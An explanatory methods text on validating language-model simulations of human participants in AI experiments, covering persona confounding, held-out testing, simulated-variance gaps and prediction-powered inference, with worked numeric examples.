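In a real experiment, a person's age, politics and habits are fixed before the researchers assign a condition. A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of these traits open, and the model fills them in after it has read the treatment. Lin, Yun and colleagues show in *The Illusion of Intervention* (May 2026) that this can confound a simulated experiment. In their example, the model may play a serious athlete when it talks to a technical AI health coach and a less active man when it talks to a general one.

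Suppose that athletes follow a coach's advice 80% of the time and inactive people 40%, whichever coach they have. The true effect of changing the coach is zero. If the simulator plays an athlete in 75% of runs with the technical coach and 25% of runs with the general one, the results are

technical coach: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70%

general coach: 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50%.

The technical coach seems to add 20 points, and the whole difference comes from simulating different people. In general,

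observed effect = true effect + bias from the change in participants.

The bias can also hide a real effect. Giving both conditions the same personas doesn't prevent it, because the change happens after the treatment.

Lin and colleagues check for this with negative controls, which are questions about things the treatment should not affect, such as a participant's race or citizenship. They compare the answers between conditions with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each answer is given. Suppose simulated participants say they are Republicans in 45% of runs in one condition and 30% in the other, Democrats in 30% and 45%, and something else in 25% of both. The distance is (15 + 15 + 0)/2 = 15 points.

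They tested six models in a survey on immigration, where the treatment was a leading statement, and in conversations with an AI that recommended or criticized a book or film. Before any correction, the negative controls differed substantially between conditions for most models. However, some of the survey's controls were questions about other political issues, and a leading statement might also change real people's answers to those. Chance also makes the distance greater than zero, even if the conditions don't truly differ. For a yes/no question with evenly split answers, this chance distance averages about 10 percentage points with 30 runs per condition and 25 with five. Researchers can estimate it by comparing two sets of runs from the same condition.

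Adding the same extra traits to the persona in both conditions often reduced the problem. Traits related to the treatment and outcome helped most, while general traits such as income and education sometimes made it worse. The estimated effects changed at first and then settled. This suggests the simulated groups became more comparable, but it doesn't show that the final estimates match the effects on people, which Lin and colleagues did not set out to test.

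### A simulator tested on held-out questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides the data needed to compare a simulator with real users. It measures accuracy on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgments for people alone, the AI alone, and people after chatting with the AI. The AI models were GPT-4o and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

The AI's score when working alone was a poor guide to how well people did with it. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 5 to 9 points, partly because people often left out information when they asked the question. Users copied the question closely, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations.

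Chang and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-4o to imitate the users, using all conversations about 237 of the questions. They held out the other 159 questions and had the simulator discuss each one with each AI ten times. The table shows how well different methods predicted people's accuracy on held-out questions that at least five people had answered.

| Prediction method | With GPT-4o: correlation, average error | With Llama: correlation, average error |
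|---|---|---|
| Score of the AI alone | 0.49, 20 points | 0.61, 20 points |
| Simulator before training | 0.41, 19 points | 0.39, 23 points |
| Simulator after training | 0.63, 15 points | 0.65, 17 points |

Before training, the simulator made too few mistakes, and it correlated less with real accuracy than the AI's own score did. Training on human conversations clearly helped. The remaining error is harder to judge because there were only about nine human answers for each pairing of a question with an AI. If people's true accuracy on a question is 70%, the accuracy measured from nine human answers will differ from that of ten simulated ones by about 17 percentage points on average, even if the simulator is perfect. If their true accuracy is 90%, the average difference will be about 11 points.

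The data were split by question, so nearly all participants must have contributed conversations to both sides, and both sides covered the same subjects and AI systems. The test therefore supports using the simulator for new questions of these kinds. It doesn't show whether the simulator could predict the effect of a new interface or type of explanation, which is what most experimenters want to know.

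### Reproducing published experiments

*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test. Its lead author works for Viewpoints AI. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate 19,447 participants and retest 133 findings from 45 marketing experiments. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 27% of the interactions, or 68% overall.

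The simulations also tended to find effects that the human studies had not, which the success rate does not show. Of the 24 findings that were clearly not significant in people (p above 0.1), 14 were significant in the simulation. The same problem appeared in a later, larger study by Cui and colleagues (2025), as described by Hullman and colleagues. Across 156 experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that had not been significant in people.

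Suppose one model had both rates, and a team used it to simulate tests of 100 ideas that work in people and 100 that don't. The team would get 81 significant results from the first group and 83 from the second, so significance would not help it tell which ideas work. Effect sizes can be more informative. In two large collections of experiments, simulated and human effects correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although the simulated effects were too large on average.

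Published experiments are also a weak test because their results may have been in the model's training data. Yeykelis and colleagues asked the model whether it knew the papers and gave it a recognition quiz on five of them, and found little sign that it had seen them. But a model's answers aren't reliable evidence of what was in its training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared people with language models. Only one of those studies tested the models on new scenarios.

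Researchers can make more modest use of simulation in piloting, where they can check any problem it reveals with people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve the wording of questions before people answer them. The researchers read the models' reasoning to see whether different demographic groups might interpret a question differently. Hullman and colleagues warn that such reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, so researchers can use it to identify questions that may be ambiguous, but not to confirm that people will understand them.

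### Validating a simulator on held-out conditions

Researchers can use simulated results as evidence about new conditions only after showing that the simulator can predict conditions it was not tuned on. The steps follow the usual order for a held-out test.

1. **Collect human data in several conditions.** For example, test 12 versions of AI advice and a control, and set aside five of the versions at random.
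2. **Tune the simulator on the others.** Choose the model, prompt and personas using only the control and the remaining seven versions.
3. **Freeze it.** Record the exact model version and the predicted effect of each held-out version.
4. **Compare the effects.** Measure how far the predictions are from the human effects, and whether they are closer than a prediction of no effect. Also calculate how far a second human sample would miss by chance.
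5. **Compare the variances.** Check whether simulated participants differ from each other, and from one item to the next, as much as people do.

Each held-out condition counts as one test of the simulator, no matter how many times the simulator is run on it. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar design by Manning and Horton (2025), who listed all variations of a task, drew a random sample, and used one part of the sample to choose prompts and the other to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy applies to the whole list, even if the model memorized some of the variations.

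An invented result shows why the fourth step needs more than a correlation.

| Held-out version | Effect in people | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6 points | +9 points |
| B | +2 points | +7 points |
| C | −3 points | +4 points |
| D | +5 points | +8 points |
| E | 0 points | +5 points |

The correlation is 0.98, and the simulator ranks all five versions correctly. But its average error is 4.6 points, while predicting no effect every time would give an error of 3.2. It also predicts a gain from version C, which makes people perform worse. A researcher could use this simulator to choose which versions to test, but not to estimate how much they help. Subtracting 4.6 points from every prediction might fix the estimates, but that correction would need testing on further conditions.

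The fifth step matters because simulated participants are often too alike. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared 40 people with 40 simulated participants from each of three models. Each played a seller setting the minimum price in 60 auctions. People's prices had a standard deviation of 23.2, compared with 8.2 to 11.7 for the models.

A researcher who planned an experiment using the smallest of these standard deviations would recruit far too few people. Detecting a 5-point difference in price with 80% power requires 43 people per group if the standard deviation is 8.2, but 338 if it is 23.2. With 43 real people per group, the power would be only about 17%.

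Feng and colleagues narrowed the gap by showing GPT-4o part of the human decision histories and asking it to continue them. The standard deviation of its prices rose to about 22, but they still varied less from round to round than people's did. This method also needs human data from the same task, so it doesn't show that the model would vary realistically in a new task.

### Combining a few people with many simulations

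Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human data to correct the simulator instead of assuming that it is accurate:

estimate = simulated average + average of (human − simulated) on matched cases.

Suppose researchers want to know how accurately the members of a recruitment website make decisions with a new AI adviser. They test 200 randomly chosen members and simulate the same 200 from their background data. They also simulate 10,000 other members.

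- The 10,000 simulated members score 78% on average.
- The 200 real members score 70%, and their simulated versions 77%, so the average difference is −7 points.
- The estimate is 78 − 7 = 71%.

The simulator's general tendency to score too high cancels out. The simulator adds only the information that the 200 people seem to be 1 point weaker than the other members.

The standard error has a part for each average:

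standard error = √(s²/N + d²/n).

N is the number of additional simulations, n is the number of people, s is the standard deviation of the simulated scores, and d is the standard deviation of the human-minus-simulated differences. More simulations shrink only the first part. If human and simulated scores both have a standard deviation of 16 points and their correlation is r, then d = 16 × √(2 − 2r).

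The 200 people alone give a standard error of 1.13 points. The table shows what the simulator adds. The weighted version multiplies the 1-point adjustment by a number close to r, so a poor simulator has less influence.

| Correlation r | Standard error, simple version | Standard error, weighted version | People needed for the weighted precision without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 points | 0.51 points | 971 |
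| 0.5 | 1.14 points | 0.98 points | 265 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 points | 1.11 points | 208 |

With a very good simulator, 200 people give an estimate nearly as precise as 1,000 people would without one. With a poor simulator, the simple version is less precise than ignoring the simulator, and even a million simulations would lower that version's standard error only from 1.44 to 1.43 points. Weighting prevents this loss of precision, but the poor simulator then adds only as much precision as eight more people would. The trained ChatBench simulator reached correlations of about 0.64 across questions. A simulator that predicted individual people's scores that well would make 200 people as informative as about 330, but individual behavior is often harder to predict.

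The correction is valid only if the 200 people are a random sample of the same population as the simulated members. The researchers also can't use these people's answers to tune the simulator, because that would make the measured differences too small. To estimate the effect of AI advice, they need people both with and without the advice, and must calculate a separate correction for each condition. This also removes the bias that Lin and colleagues describe, because any change in the simulated participants becomes part of the measured difference in that condition. Researchers can't correct the results for a condition that no person has tried, because they have no difference to measure.
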